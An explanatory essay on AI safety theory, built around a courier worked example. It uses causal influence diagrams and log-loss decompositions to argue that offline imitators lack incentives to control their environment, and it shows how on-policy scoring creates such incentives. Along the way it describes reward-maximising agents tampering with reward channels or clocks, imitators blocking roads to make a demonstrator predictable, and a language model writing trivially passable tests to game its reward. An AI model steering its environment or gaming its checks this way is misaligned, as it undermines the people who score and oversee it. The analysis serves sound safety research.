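# Why an imitator trained on log loss has no incentive to control its environment, and when that holds

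## What is being claimed about imitators?

In imitation learning, engineers record what a demonstrator (a person or another program) did in many situations, train a model to predict those actions, and then let the model act on its own predictions. Some robots and driving software learn this way, as do language models in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Some AI safety researchers hold that a model trained only to predict a demonstrator has no incentive to take control of its surroundings, because nothing it could change there would improve its score. This claim is narrow and depends on how the predictions are scored.

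A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, based on everything that has happened so far. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both the demonstrator and the imitator as policies. The demonstrator is the policy, usually a person's, that supplies the examples, and the imitator tries to pick actions with the same probabilities. Other papers call the demonstrator an expert or a teacher.

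The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes as directly mimicking the expert's policy. The paper contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function that favours the expert's behaviour. The claim concerns only behaviour cloning, not systems that infer a reward and then pursue it. Behaviour cloning is normally offline, meaning that the demonstrations are recorded before training starts and the imitator's outputs don't alter them. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), these recorded sequences are the only information the learner can draw on. During training, the imitator outputs probabilities, which a program compares with what the demonstrator did, and none of its outputs are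 carried out as actions.

### A courier at a fork

Suppose a bicycle courier comes to a fork each morning after leaving her depot. She turns left on 80% of mornings and right on 20%, and nothing about the morning predicts which way she will turn. Her firm trains an imitator on several years of records of these turns and plans to let it steer a delivery robot along the same streets.

The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the action the demonstrator took. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An imitator that gives "left" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits on a morning when the courier goes left and 2.32 bits when she goes right. If she goes left on 80% of mornings, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits a morning.

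No imitator can average less. Write $p(a)$ for the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$ and $q(a)$ for the probability the imitator gives it. Adding and subtracting $\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ splits the expected log loss in two:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy depends only on the demonstrator. It is the loss that remains when the imitator assigns the correct probabilities but the demonstrator's action is still uncertain. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q(a)/p(a)$ and averaging over the demonstrator's actions gives $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \le \sum_a q(a)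 - 1 \le 0$, and the left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every action.

For the courier, whose entropy is 0.72 bits, the sums come out like this:

| Probability the imitator gives to "left" | Expected log loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.62 |
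| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

An imitator that always answered "left" would match the courier's turn on 80% of mornings. One that answered at random, saying "left" with probability 0.8, would match it on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The constant answer would therefore do better on a score that counted correct answers. Under log loss, the constant answer would incur an infinite loss the first morning she went right, because it gave that turn zero probability.

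Matching the spread of choices can matter for its own sake. Cohen and colleagues describe a hypothetical travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients and varies her choices from night to night by intuition. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other pattern as under the one the client wants. Suppose a client wants plenty of vegetarian dishes two nights in three, but an imitator always picks the more likely option and so recommends a restaurant with plenty of them every night. Each recommendation is 1.5 times as likely under "always" as under "two in three", so the client quits on the twelfth night, when the ratio reaches about 130.

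### Two ways for the loss to fall

Real demonstrators face many situations, so the loss is an average over all those in the record. In *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, Wang and Yang (2026) state this averaged identity for robots: expected log loss equals the average entropy of the expert's action, given the history so far, plus the average KL divergence. Two policies scored on the same record have the same entropy term, so their losses differ only in KL divergence. Engineers can therefore rank the policies without knowing the entropy.

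A lower log loss does not reliably mean a closer match to the expert when the losses are measured on different records. In a small worked example, Wang and Yang kept one policy fixed and changed only how often each situation came up. The policy then matched the expert less well, and the KL divergence rose by 0.042 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The log loss still fell by 0.065 nats, because the new mix of situations was easier to predict and the entropy had dropped by 0.107 nats.

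The entropy term could give an imitator an incentive to steer. Suppose the delivery robot parks itself across the right-hand road. The courier now goes left every morning, so the entropy of her choice drops from 0.72 bits to zero, and an imitator that knows about the obstruction can predict her perfectly. Blocking the road would lower the imitator's loss by 0.72 bits a morning if the blocked mornings counted towards the score. In offline training they do not count, because the firm closed the file before the robot first moved. The entropy term is therefore constant, and the imitator's outputs affect only the KL term, which shrinks as they match the courier's probabilities more closely.

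### What "incentive" means here

Researchers make this reasoning exact with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as squares and utilities, the quantities a decision-maker tries to maximise, as diamonds. Other nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as weather or traffic. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see when choosing, and any other arrow shows that one thing influences another. For an imitator, the decision is the set of probabilities it outputs and the utility is minus the log loss.

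*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains incentives with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects the grass, so he would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler can't change it. The sprinkler can change the grass, which he wants to be greener. He therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the grass but not over the weather. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced that term for cases where a decision can change utility by changing some variable. Similarly, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), points out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could bring that about.

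An incentive in this sense is a fact about how a system's score depends on its outputs. It is not a feeling or a wish, nor a forecast of behaviour. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and only if we assume the system is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A system can miss a strategy that would raise its score, and it can end up doing things that never raised its score.

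Training also differs from use. Once training ends, engineers freeze the model's parameters and it receives no more scores, so its utility becomes "a kind of fiction", as Everitt and colleagues admitted in their 2019 paper. They argue that the fiction is still useful for prediction because the system acts as if it were optimising the old score. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question that no diagram can settle.

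### The claim and its opposite

An imitator that minimises log loss on a fixed record of demonstrations has no instrumental control incentive over anything in its environment, because its outputs affect the loss only directly. Its best policy is to copy the demonstrator's probabilities in every recorded situation. Everitt, Kumar and their co-authors gave an early version of this claim for supervised learning in general, which is any training on inputs paired with correct answers. The system's outputs cannot affect those answers. On their account, the system keeps acting after release as if this were still true, whether or not it is.

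The robot still affects its environment. It will move parcels and get in people's way, and if the courier props a gate open one day in ten, a perfect copy will prop it open equally often. The claim excludes only influence that the imitator would exert because doing so lowers the loss.

A reward-maximising agent does have an incentive to control its environment. If the firm gives the same robot reward points for each parcel that arrives before noon, the robot can raise its score by clearing rivals off the road or by tampering with the clock that stamps the deliveries. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent of this kind. When people send it a large reward to signal that the world is in a good state, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal was the sending of the reward itself. The agent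 then has an incentive to take over the channel that delivers the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss imitation learning as one of several ways round the problem, and they have concerns about each.

### Who relies on it

The claim matters in practice because the most capable AI systems begin as predictors. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive "base policy". If prediction alone creates no incentive to control the environment, researchers can look for such incentives mainly in the reward training that follows. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) goes further and argues that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

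*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the heaviest recent use of this claim. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor that estimates how likely a given statement is to be true. It requires the predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning the training signal may not depend on how the predictor's outputs affect the world. The dataset is fixed, and the predictor has, in the paper's word, no "stake" in any outcome.

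But Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid making this predictor an imitator of people, because they think that training a system to reproduce human writing plausibly leads it to reproduce human drives too, including self-preservation. They keep the fixed dataset, but for them the lack of an incentive in the training signal is only part of a case for safety.

### Five assumptions

The claim needs five conditions, and the courier shows what each of them excludes.

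1. The imitator does not choose its inputs. The mornings on file came about through the weather, the traffic and the courier's own riding. Once the robot drives, its turns decide which junctions it meets next. A firm that went on scoring it there would be scoring it on situations it had helped to create, and parking across the road could pay.

2. The demonstrator stays fixed. In any given situation the courier must keep the same probabilities whether or not there is a robot about. If she learns over the months to leave the steep streets to the robot, the next file will describe a different courier.

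3. No output affects the answer that the firm will mark it against. A courier who hears the forecast "left" before she sets off may go left because she heard it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* has a cruder example, a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

4. The learning algorithm ignores downstream effects. A fixed file is not enough to secure this, because developers also select among models. Bengio and colleagues rule out one easily missed case: a developer who keeps several saved versions of a model and picks the one with the lowest error after release. That choice favours whichever version made the world easier to predict, even if every version trained on the same old file.

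5. Training reaches the exact optimum. The identity proves that copying the courier's probabilities is best, but a real network always keeps some KL divergence from her. The size of that divergence does not fix the form of the error. One imitator might blunder at random, while another with the same loss errs in the same direction every time.

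## Why does the causal diagram show no incentive to steer?

A causal influence diagram shows, arrow by arrow, why the firm's imitator gains nothing by blocking a road and which missing arrows that conclusion depends on.

### The imitation diagram

Take a single morning from the file. Six variables describe it:

- The situation, $S$, is everything about the morning that the imitator can see, such as the weather and the traffic.
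- The demonstrator's action, $A$, is the turn the courier took.
- The prediction, $Q$, is the pair of probabilities that the imitator gives to "left" and "right". This is the decision node.
- The sampled action, $B$, is a turn picked at random with those probabilities, which the robot then makes.
- Later events, $E$, include where the robot ends up and whose way it blocks.
- The log score, $U$, is $\log Q(A)$, which is minus the log loss. This is the utility node.

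Most of the arrows fit on one line:

$$S \to A \to U \leftarrow Q \to B \to E$$

Three more arrows run from $S$ to $Q$, from $S$ to $E$ and from $A$ to $E$. The score depends only on the prediction and the courier's turn.

During offline training nobody acts on the predictions, so a minimal diagram would leave out $B$ and $E$. Keeping them makes the test harder, because the robot then acts on the same prediction that the firm scores against its file. If the score creates no incentive to steer even in that case, it creates none while the robot is parked.

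Everitt and colleagues drew nearly the same graph for supervised learning in their 2019 paper on safety frameworks. Their graph has a question in place of the situation in the courier's diagram, an answer in place of the prediction, and the correct label in place of her turn. They note that theorem proving also has this structure when a program can check each proposed proof.

The prediction and the sampled action need separate nodes because the firm scores only the prediction. On a morning when the courier went left, a prediction of 80% "left" gets the same score whichever way the robot then turns. If the firm instead gave a point whenever the robot's turn matched the courier's, the diagram would have an arrow from $B$ to $U$, creating a path from the prediction, through the robot's turn, to the score.

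The modeller partly chooses how finely to divide up the world, and a coarse division can make the diagram show an incentive that doesn't exist. Suppose someone merged the courier's turn and the later events into one node called "the state of the world". The prediction influences that node and the node influences the score, so the graph would have a route from prediction to score through the world. For the courier's file, this route is only an artefact of the merging, because the prediction affects one part of the world and the score depends on another. Everitt and colleagues drew the same graph for a stock forecaster, where the route is real because the published forecasts move the price that decides the forecaster's score.

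### Rerunning a morning

A causal diagram shows only which variables depend on which, so *Agent Incentives* adds a structural causal influence model for doing calculations. Every variable in the model has finitely many possible values. Every variable except the decision is a fixed function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random draw, and the draws are independent of one another. For instance, the courier goes left if her draw falls in the first 80% of its range. We write $\varepsilon$ for all the draws. Together, $\varepsilon$ and the imitator's policy determine everything that happens that morning, so we can rerun the morning with the same draws and change one thing.

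This framework requires finitely many values and a real number for every score, so log loss needs two small adjustments. We can round the predicted probabilities to whole percentages and replace the infinite loss for a turn that was given 0% probability with a large finite loss, such as 100 bits. With these changes, the best prediction for the courier is still 80%.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares two runs of the same morning. For a variable $X$, a situation $s$ and an alternative decision $d$, it asks whether

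$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid s\,\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U\mid s\,\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the decision had been $d$. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, the expected utility if $X$ took the value $X_d$ while the actual decision and everything $X$ does not affect stayed the same. An earlier version by Carey and colleagues states explicitly that, for every optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some alternative decision in some situation with positive probability.

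The robot that earns points for parcels delivered before noon has an instrumental control incentive over their arrival time. Let $X$ be the arrival time of a parcel, and suppose the best policy delivers it at eleven. If the robot had stayed at the depot, the parcel would never have arrived. Now suppose the robot follows the best policy but $X$ is set to "never". The robot loses its points, and this difference in score shows that it has the incentive.

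Now let $X$ be the imitator's sampled turn. The imitator's best prediction is 80% "left", and on this morning the robot goes left. If the imitator had predicted 1% "left", the robot would almost certainly have gone right. Now suppose we keep the 80% prediction but force the robot to go right. The score stays the same, because the firm still compares the prediction with the courier's recorded turn.

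Everitt, Fox and colleagues also describe the test as if the agent had two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has an incentive over $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

### The theorem and its proof

*Agent Incentives* proves (Theorem 18) that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path, following the arrows forwards, from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with those arrows has the incentive.

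The safety argument uses only half of this, the half that rules incentives out. Suppose no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Then either no path leads from the decision to $X$, or no path leads from $X$ to the utility. (If both existed, we could join them end to end and get a path through $X$.)

Suppose first that no path leads from the decision to $X$. The value of $X$ comes from its parents, theirs from their own parents, and so on back to the random draws. The decision is not in that chain, so a different decision would have left $X$ unchanged, and $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. Forcing $X$ to take the value it already had changes nothing, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

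If instead no path leads from $X$ to the utility, then computing the utility does not involve $X$. Forcing $X$ to any value, including $X_d(\varepsilon)$, leaves the utility unchanged, so again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

The two utilities agree for every $\varepsilon$, so their averages agree in every situation, and there is no incentive over $X$.

For the imitator, the theorem gives this:

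| Variable | Path from the prediction to it? | Path from it to the log score? | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | No | Yes | No |
| Courier's turn | No | Yes | No |
| Robot's sampled turn | Yes | No | No |
| Later events | Yes | No | No |
| Log score | Yes | It is the score | Yes |

The imitator's incentive over the score itself is trivial, because it can raise the score only through the direct arrow from its prediction, which means by predicting well. Each of the other variables in the table either affects the score or can be affected by the prediction, but not both.

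The theorem also holds for sets of variables, as Carey (2024) proves in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The imitator therefore has no incentive to control the courier's turn and later events taken together, even though the turn affects its loss and it can affect the later events.

The definition covers only optimal policies, but the proof doesn't depend on optimality, and Carey states this step for any policy. A half-trained imitator's score is independent of later events, just as a perfect one's is. Optimality does matter for predicting behaviour, because the theorem doesn't specify what a half-trained imitator does instead of copying the courier's probabilities.

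By the other half of the theorem, an incentive is possible whenever there is a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. For any such path, *Agent Incentives* constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each variable on the path copies the one before. The incentive is present in that model, so no stricter test could work from the arrows alone. But a path does not establish that a particular system has the incentive or, as Carey notes, how strong it would be.

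### What control would be worth

The imitator would still benefit if somebody else made the courier predictable. *Agent Incentives* captures this with the older concept of value of control. A variable $X$ has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{g^X}\big]$$

where $g^X$ is any new rule for how $X$ depends on its parents. In words, the agent could do better if it were allowed to rewrite that rule as well as choose its policy. The graphical test is a directed path from $X$ to the utility, after deleting any arrow that brings the agent information it cannot use. There is no requirement that the decision can reach $X$.

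Blocking the road would give full control of the courier's turn and save 0.72 bits a morning. Partial control, such as a rule that sent her left on 90% of mornings, would reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits and save 0.25. But the diagram has no arrow from the prediction to her turn, so the imitator cannot use its prediction to reduce its loss in either way.

Some of the value lies in better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories to eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would benefit if its user exercised more, and also if a firmware update made the step count more accurate. An imitator that watches the road through a blurred camera would likewise have a lower loss with a sharper one if the blur hid something that affected the courier's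 choice, but its prediction has no path to the camera either.

If the causal diagram is correct, wanting to control a variable that the agent cannot reach does not change what the agent does. Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors compare this to wishing that gravity were weaker, which we can do little about. They worry that diagrams are sometimes wrong about what an agent can reach. In 2014, someone showed that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game could make the game run arbitrary code, a possibility that a diagram of the game would probably have left out.

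So we can use value of control to find where an overlooked arrow would be a problem. In the imitation diagram, a single arrow from the robot's turn to the courier's turn would complete a path from the prediction, through both turns, to the score. An overlooked arrow from the robot's turn to the local pigeons would change nothing unless the pigeons affected the courier or the score.

An agent can respond to something it has no incentive to control. In *Agent Incentives*, an agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would decide differently after some outside change to that variable. This is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the variable to the decision, again ignoring information the agent cannot use. If the courier avoided the steep road in the rain, a good imitator would have to respond to rain. It would have no response incentive on her turn,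 because it predicts the turn without seeing it. If she always stopped for a raised hand, a perfect imitator would predict that too. This is one way an imitator can come to obey a command without being rewarded for obedience.

### Influence without an incentive

The robot's turn and the later events have no instrumental control incentive, but the prediction still affects both. Everitt, Carey and colleagues added "instrumental" to the term to separate control as a means to an end from control that arises as a side effect, as they explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*.

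Carey's thesis captures the side effects with the concept of an impact incentive. A variable has an impact incentive, relative to some baseline policy, if every optimal policy makes it differ from its baseline value by more than a chosen threshold for at least one setting of the random draws. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if there is no path from the variable to the utility.

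By that test, the imitation diagram admits impact incentives on both the robot's turn and later events. If the baseline is a robot that always goes right, every optimal imitator differs from it by going left on 80% of mornings, so it delivers different parcels first and gets in different people's way. Carey's own example is a content recommender. If the persuasive videos happen to be the ones that users would click on anyway, the recommender can change people's opinions without gaining anything from the change.

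The diagram also shows no incentive for the imitator to avoid influence. If copying the courier means splashing pedestrians, the imitator's score does not improve when it spares them. The score does not depend on what the imitator predicts in situations that never occur in the file, so some optimal policies act sensibly in those situations and others do terrible things.

An engineer could add a penalty, called an impact measure, for moving some variable away from its baseline. But the penalty adds a path from the decision through that variable to the utility. As Carey points out, the system then has an instrumental control incentive over the variable, because it has to hold it in place. The engineer may want this, for example if other people are also pushing on the variable. But this kind of safety differs from the imitator's indifference, since a system with an incentive to guard a variable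 is not indifferent to it.

### Is it the right diagram?

All this depends on the arrows being causal. Everitt and colleagues' rule in the safety-frameworks paper is that a directed path should lead from one variable to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. Statistics from the file may not show whether it could. Suppose the imitator's forecasts match the courier's turns very closely. Perhaps both depend on the weather, or she reads the forecast at breakfast and follows it. The same records are consistent with both explanations, but the imitator has a path to her turn only in the second. The firm could find out which is right by showing her random forecasts and seeing whether her turns changed.

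The diagram should also include the scoring equipment if anything can alter it. The reward function is fixed in ordinary diagrams of reinforcement learning, but Everitt and colleagues add nodes for it where a physical system computes the reward and the agent could modify that system. The file of turns can also require this. If the robot could reach the server where the firm keeps the file, later events would include edits to the recorded answers, and a path would run from the prediction through those edits to the score. "Fixed record" therefore has to mean that nothing downstream of the prediction can change the record before the firm uses it.

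People who react to the imitator's policy, such as a courier who adapts to the robot, are harder to represent in the causal diagram. Carey warns that when another player can observe a policy and respond strategically to it, the two policies may influence each other along paths that the single-agent diagram does not show.

A deeper difficulty is that the result depends on which part of a system we treat as the agent. Carey illustrates this with an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a reinforcement learner that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has an instrumental control incentive over the next state of the world, because that state determines the reward. But if we treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the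 agent, its utility is the estimate, which exists before anything happens in the world, so its effect on the next state counts as a side effect. The second diagram therefore shows no incentive, even though the machine is the same and its influence on the world may still be finely tuned to produce reward.

The Q-learner only appeared to have no incentive to steer, and I think comparing it with the imitator partly supports the imitator's result. The Q-learner's estimates came from rewards that followed its own earlier actions, so information about how those actions affected the world shaped its current behaviour. An offline imitator gets no such information, because nothing in training measures the effects of its outputs. Widening the diagram to include the whole training run therefore adds no path from its outputs through the world to its score. The support is only partial because the imitator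 can still acquire finely tuned influence from the demonstrator, if she was pursuing control herself.

### More than one prediction

The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but a real file holds thousands of turns. In the account where they imagine two copies of a decision, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend the theorem. A modeller can treat each prediction as its own decision and hold the others fixed, or treat the whole policy as one decision that determines every prediction.

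The two methods give the same result for an offline file. Monday's situation and the courier's turn on Monday may affect Tuesday's situation, which affects her turn on Tuesday. The imitator's prediction for Monday affects only Monday's score. If each prediction is its own decision, its only path to a score is direct. If the policy is the decision, it has one path to Monday's score through Monday's prediction and another to Tuesday's score through Tuesday's prediction. None of these paths passes through a situation or anything the courier does.

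Carey's thesis makes the first method rigorous. An incentive at one decision can depend on what happens at the others. In Carey's example, a lock has the combination 9-9, and the agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if the first is already 9, because otherwise the lock won't open. Carey therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive, according to whether it must hold for all policies or only some, and whether only optimal policies count. To rule out all four at a given decision, one turns every other decision into an ordinary chance node and applies the single-decision test. If the test finds no path, none of the four exists at that decision. The test finds no path for any prediction on the courier's file, however many mornings the file contains.

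The methods can give different results once the robot drives and the firm scores it wherever it ends up. Monday's prediction then affects the turn sampled on Monday. That turn affects Tuesday's situation and the courier's action there, and therefore Tuesday's score. If the whole policy is one decision whose utility is the sum of the scores, a path runs through Tuesday's situation to that utility, and the theorem no longer rules out an incentive to control the situation. If Monday's prediction is a separate decision whose utility is Monday's score alone, the path doesn't reach that utility, so there is no such incentive.

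*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the second kind of diagram to design a training method. MONA is a form of reinforcement learning that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that a MONA agent choosing an action has no control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. The theorem also gives the MONA agent an incentive to control the current state. Since that state comes before the action, this looks more like value of control, and the paper's informal explanation of "control incentive" fits that reading.

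Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that changing the incentives in the diagram can change behaviour. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA training it did not, and its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. But when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes, multi-step cheating could come back, because the approval restored a path from the action through its consequences to the reward. They also caution that removing the incentive does not guarantee that the trained policy will behave accordingly.

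Both ways of drawing a sequence of decisions have limits. Holding the other decisions fixed is unrealistic if they would change in response, as Everitt, Fox and their co-authors acknowledge. Treating the policy as a single decision hides which action an incentive belongs to, and it works only when there is one agent. It can still be the better choice when people sometimes override the system's actions, because the system then controls its policy but not always what it does. An imitator makes every prediction with the same network weights, which is a reason to treat its policy as one decision, though a training algorithm that gives Monday's prediction no credit for Tuesday's score is a reason to treat the predictions separately.

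## What changes when the imitator's actions decide where it is scored?

On-policy training scores an imitator in situations its own actions led to. The courier's firm could do this by letting the robot drive while the courier watches through its camera. At each junction she says which way she would have gone, and the firm scores the robot's prediction against her answer. On-policy training breaks the first of the five conditions, that the imitator does not choose its inputs, even if the other four hold.

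### One arrow moves

Take two junctions in a row, and number the variables from the earlier diagram by junction. Offline, the courier's own first turn led to the second situation, so an arrow ran from $A_1$ to $S_2$. On-policy, the robot's sampled turn leads there, and an arrow from $B_1$ to $S_2$ takes its place. This creates a path from the first prediction to the second score:

$$Q_1 \to B_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to U_2$$

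As with the Monday and Tuesday scores earlier, an incentive to control the second situation is now possible if the whole policy counts as one decision. Whether there is one depends on the numbers. Write $d_q^t(s)$ for the probability that an imitator with policy $q$ is in situation $s$ at step $t$, and $H(s)$ for the entropy of the demonstrator's action there. The total expected log loss is

$$L(q)=\sum_{t}\sum_s d_q^t(s)\,\Big[H(s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

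Offline, the loss would be weighted by the demonstrator's own frequencies $d_p^t$ instead of $d_q^t$, so the entropy terms would add up to a constant. On-policy, the imitator can lower the total either by matching the demonstrator more closely or by changing how often each situation comes up. A perfect copy has zero KL divergence, so its loss is the demonstrator's expected entropy over the situations the demonstrator normally reaches. Any other policy has a lower loss than a perfect copy if it avoids more entropy than it adds in KL divergence.

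### A two-state example

Suppose the demonstrator starts by going left or right with probability 0.5 each. Going left leads to a state where her next action is certain. Going right leads to a state where she picks one of 16 actions with equal probability, so her next action has 4 bits of entropy. The imitator knows these probabilities. It predicts her first action, samples its own action from that prediction, and then predicts what she would do in the state it has reached.

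If the imitator gives "left" a probability of $x$ and predicts perfectly afterwards, its total loss in bits is

$$L(x) = -\tfrac12\log_2 x-\tfrac12\log_2(1-x)+4(1-x)$$

Copying the demonstrator ($x=0.5$) costs 1 bit at the start and an average of 2 bits afterwards, or 3 bits in all. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{2x-1}{x(1-x)}=8\ln 2,$$

so the best $x$ is about 0.85, with a total loss of about 2.09 bits. The first prediction becomes worse, costing 1.49 bits instead of 1, but the average cost of the second falls from 2 bits to 0.60.

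The imitator with the lowest loss therefore goes left 85% of the time, although it has learned that the demonstrator does so only half the time. It steers towards the state where she is predictable. That state need not be otherwise good or safe, since a courier stuck behind a locked gate is also very easy to predict.

The formal test confirms that the imitator has an instrumental control incentive over the second state. If the first prediction stays at 85% "left" but the second state is set to the one that a policy of always going right would have reached, the expected loss rises from 2.09 bits to 5.49.

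### Actions the demonstrator never takes

The same trade-off applies to any number of actions. Let $V(a)$ be the loss still to come after action $a$, measured in nats. For every action that the demonstrator sometimes takes, the best prediction is

$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\lambda+V(a)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Actions that lead to high losses later become rarer than they were for the demonstrator.

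The best policy can include actions that the courier never takes. Suppose she always drives on, but the robot could reduce its later loss by $v$ nats by parking across the road. If it assigns probability $q$ to driving on, its expected loss is $-\ln q+qv$, plus a constant. When $v$ is greater than 1, this is lowest at $q=1/v$, so the best policy sometimes parks if parking saves more than 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. Blocking the right-hand road in the original example saves 0.72 bits a morning. If the robot could keep the road blocked for three scored mornings, it would save 2.17 bits, and the best policy would park there about one time in three.

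These sums identify the policy with the lowest total loss, not the policy that a training algorithm would find.

### Scoring by KL divergence alone

The incentive in the two-state example came from the entropy, so the firm could try leaving the entropy out of the score. The score would then be only the sum of the KL divergences from the demonstrator to the imitator in each situation the imitator reaches. Copying the demonstrator would have a total loss of zero, which no policy can beat, and the best probability for "left" would go back to 0.5.

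The arrows have not changed, so the graph still permits an incentive, but this model has none. If we force a perfect copier into the right-hand state, its loss there is still zero. The same holds in any environment, because a policy that matches the demonstrator everywhere can't lower its loss by being in a different state. Other policies might also reach zero loss while predicting badly in states they never visit, and forcing them into those states would raise their loss. But Carey and colleagues' definition requires every optimal policy to show this effect, so one perfect copier rules the incentive out.

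Minimising log loss in the learner's own situations is the same problem as minimising KL divergence there if the situations are fixed, or if the demonstrator is equally unpredictable everywhere. In the two-state example neither condition holds, and the answers are 0.85 and 0.5. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) treats the two problems as the same.

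A firm with a human demonstrator can't easily switch to the KL score. The courier gives one answer at each junction, which is enough to calculate a log loss. To calculate the KL divergence, the firm would also need her probabilities, which it could estimate only from many answers in similar situations.

If the demonstrator is another program, trainers can often read its probabilities directly. They do this in distillation, where one language model (the student) learns to predict another (the teacher). The two scores can differ widely in this setting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a training run in which the KL divergence became small on text that the student had written, while the teacher's entropy approached 12 nats, close to the entropy of a uniformly random choice from its whole vocabulary.

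### When the copy is imperfect

Now suppose the imitator can't avoid being wrong by $e$ bits in the right-hand state, perhaps because the demonstrator reads a sign there that the robot's camera can't make out. Its total KL divergence is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 x-\tfrac12\log_2(1-x)-1+e(1-x)$$

For small $e$, the best probability for "left" is about $0.5+\frac{\ln 2}{4}e$, or $0.5+0.17e$. The imitator again has an incentive to steer, now toward the state where it makes smaller errors, however predictable the demonstrator is.

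A small error creates only a weak incentive. The shift is proportional to $e$, but it reduces the loss by only about $0.087e^2$ bits. With an error of 0.1 bits, the imitator goes left 51.7% of the time and reduces its loss by less than a thousandth of a bit.

But errors add up over later steps. If going right led to 100 junctions with an error of 0.01 bits at each, the imitator could avoid one bit of error by going left, and its best probability for "left" would be 0.66. The gain from steering therefore depends on the total error an early action can avoid, which can be large even when the average error per prediction is low.

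So when the imitator's actions influence where it is scored, a KL score removes the incentive only at the exact optimum, which real networks don't reach. In offline training, an error at the right-hand state creates no such incentive, as long as the network can adjust its two predictions separately. That state makes up half of the second steps in a file of the demonstrator's own journeys, whatever the imitator does. The error there therefore adds a constant $e/2$ to the loss, and the best first prediction is still 0.5.

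It is sometimes prudent for an imitator to avoid situations it doesn't understand, but Ke and colleagues describe a case where this goes badly. An expert driver always stays on a race track. The learner leaves the track at once and reaches states that the expert never visits, where it happens to predict perfectly what the expert would do, so its loss there is zero. They say that leaving the track is probably the optimal solution for some restricted sets of policies.

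### DAgger

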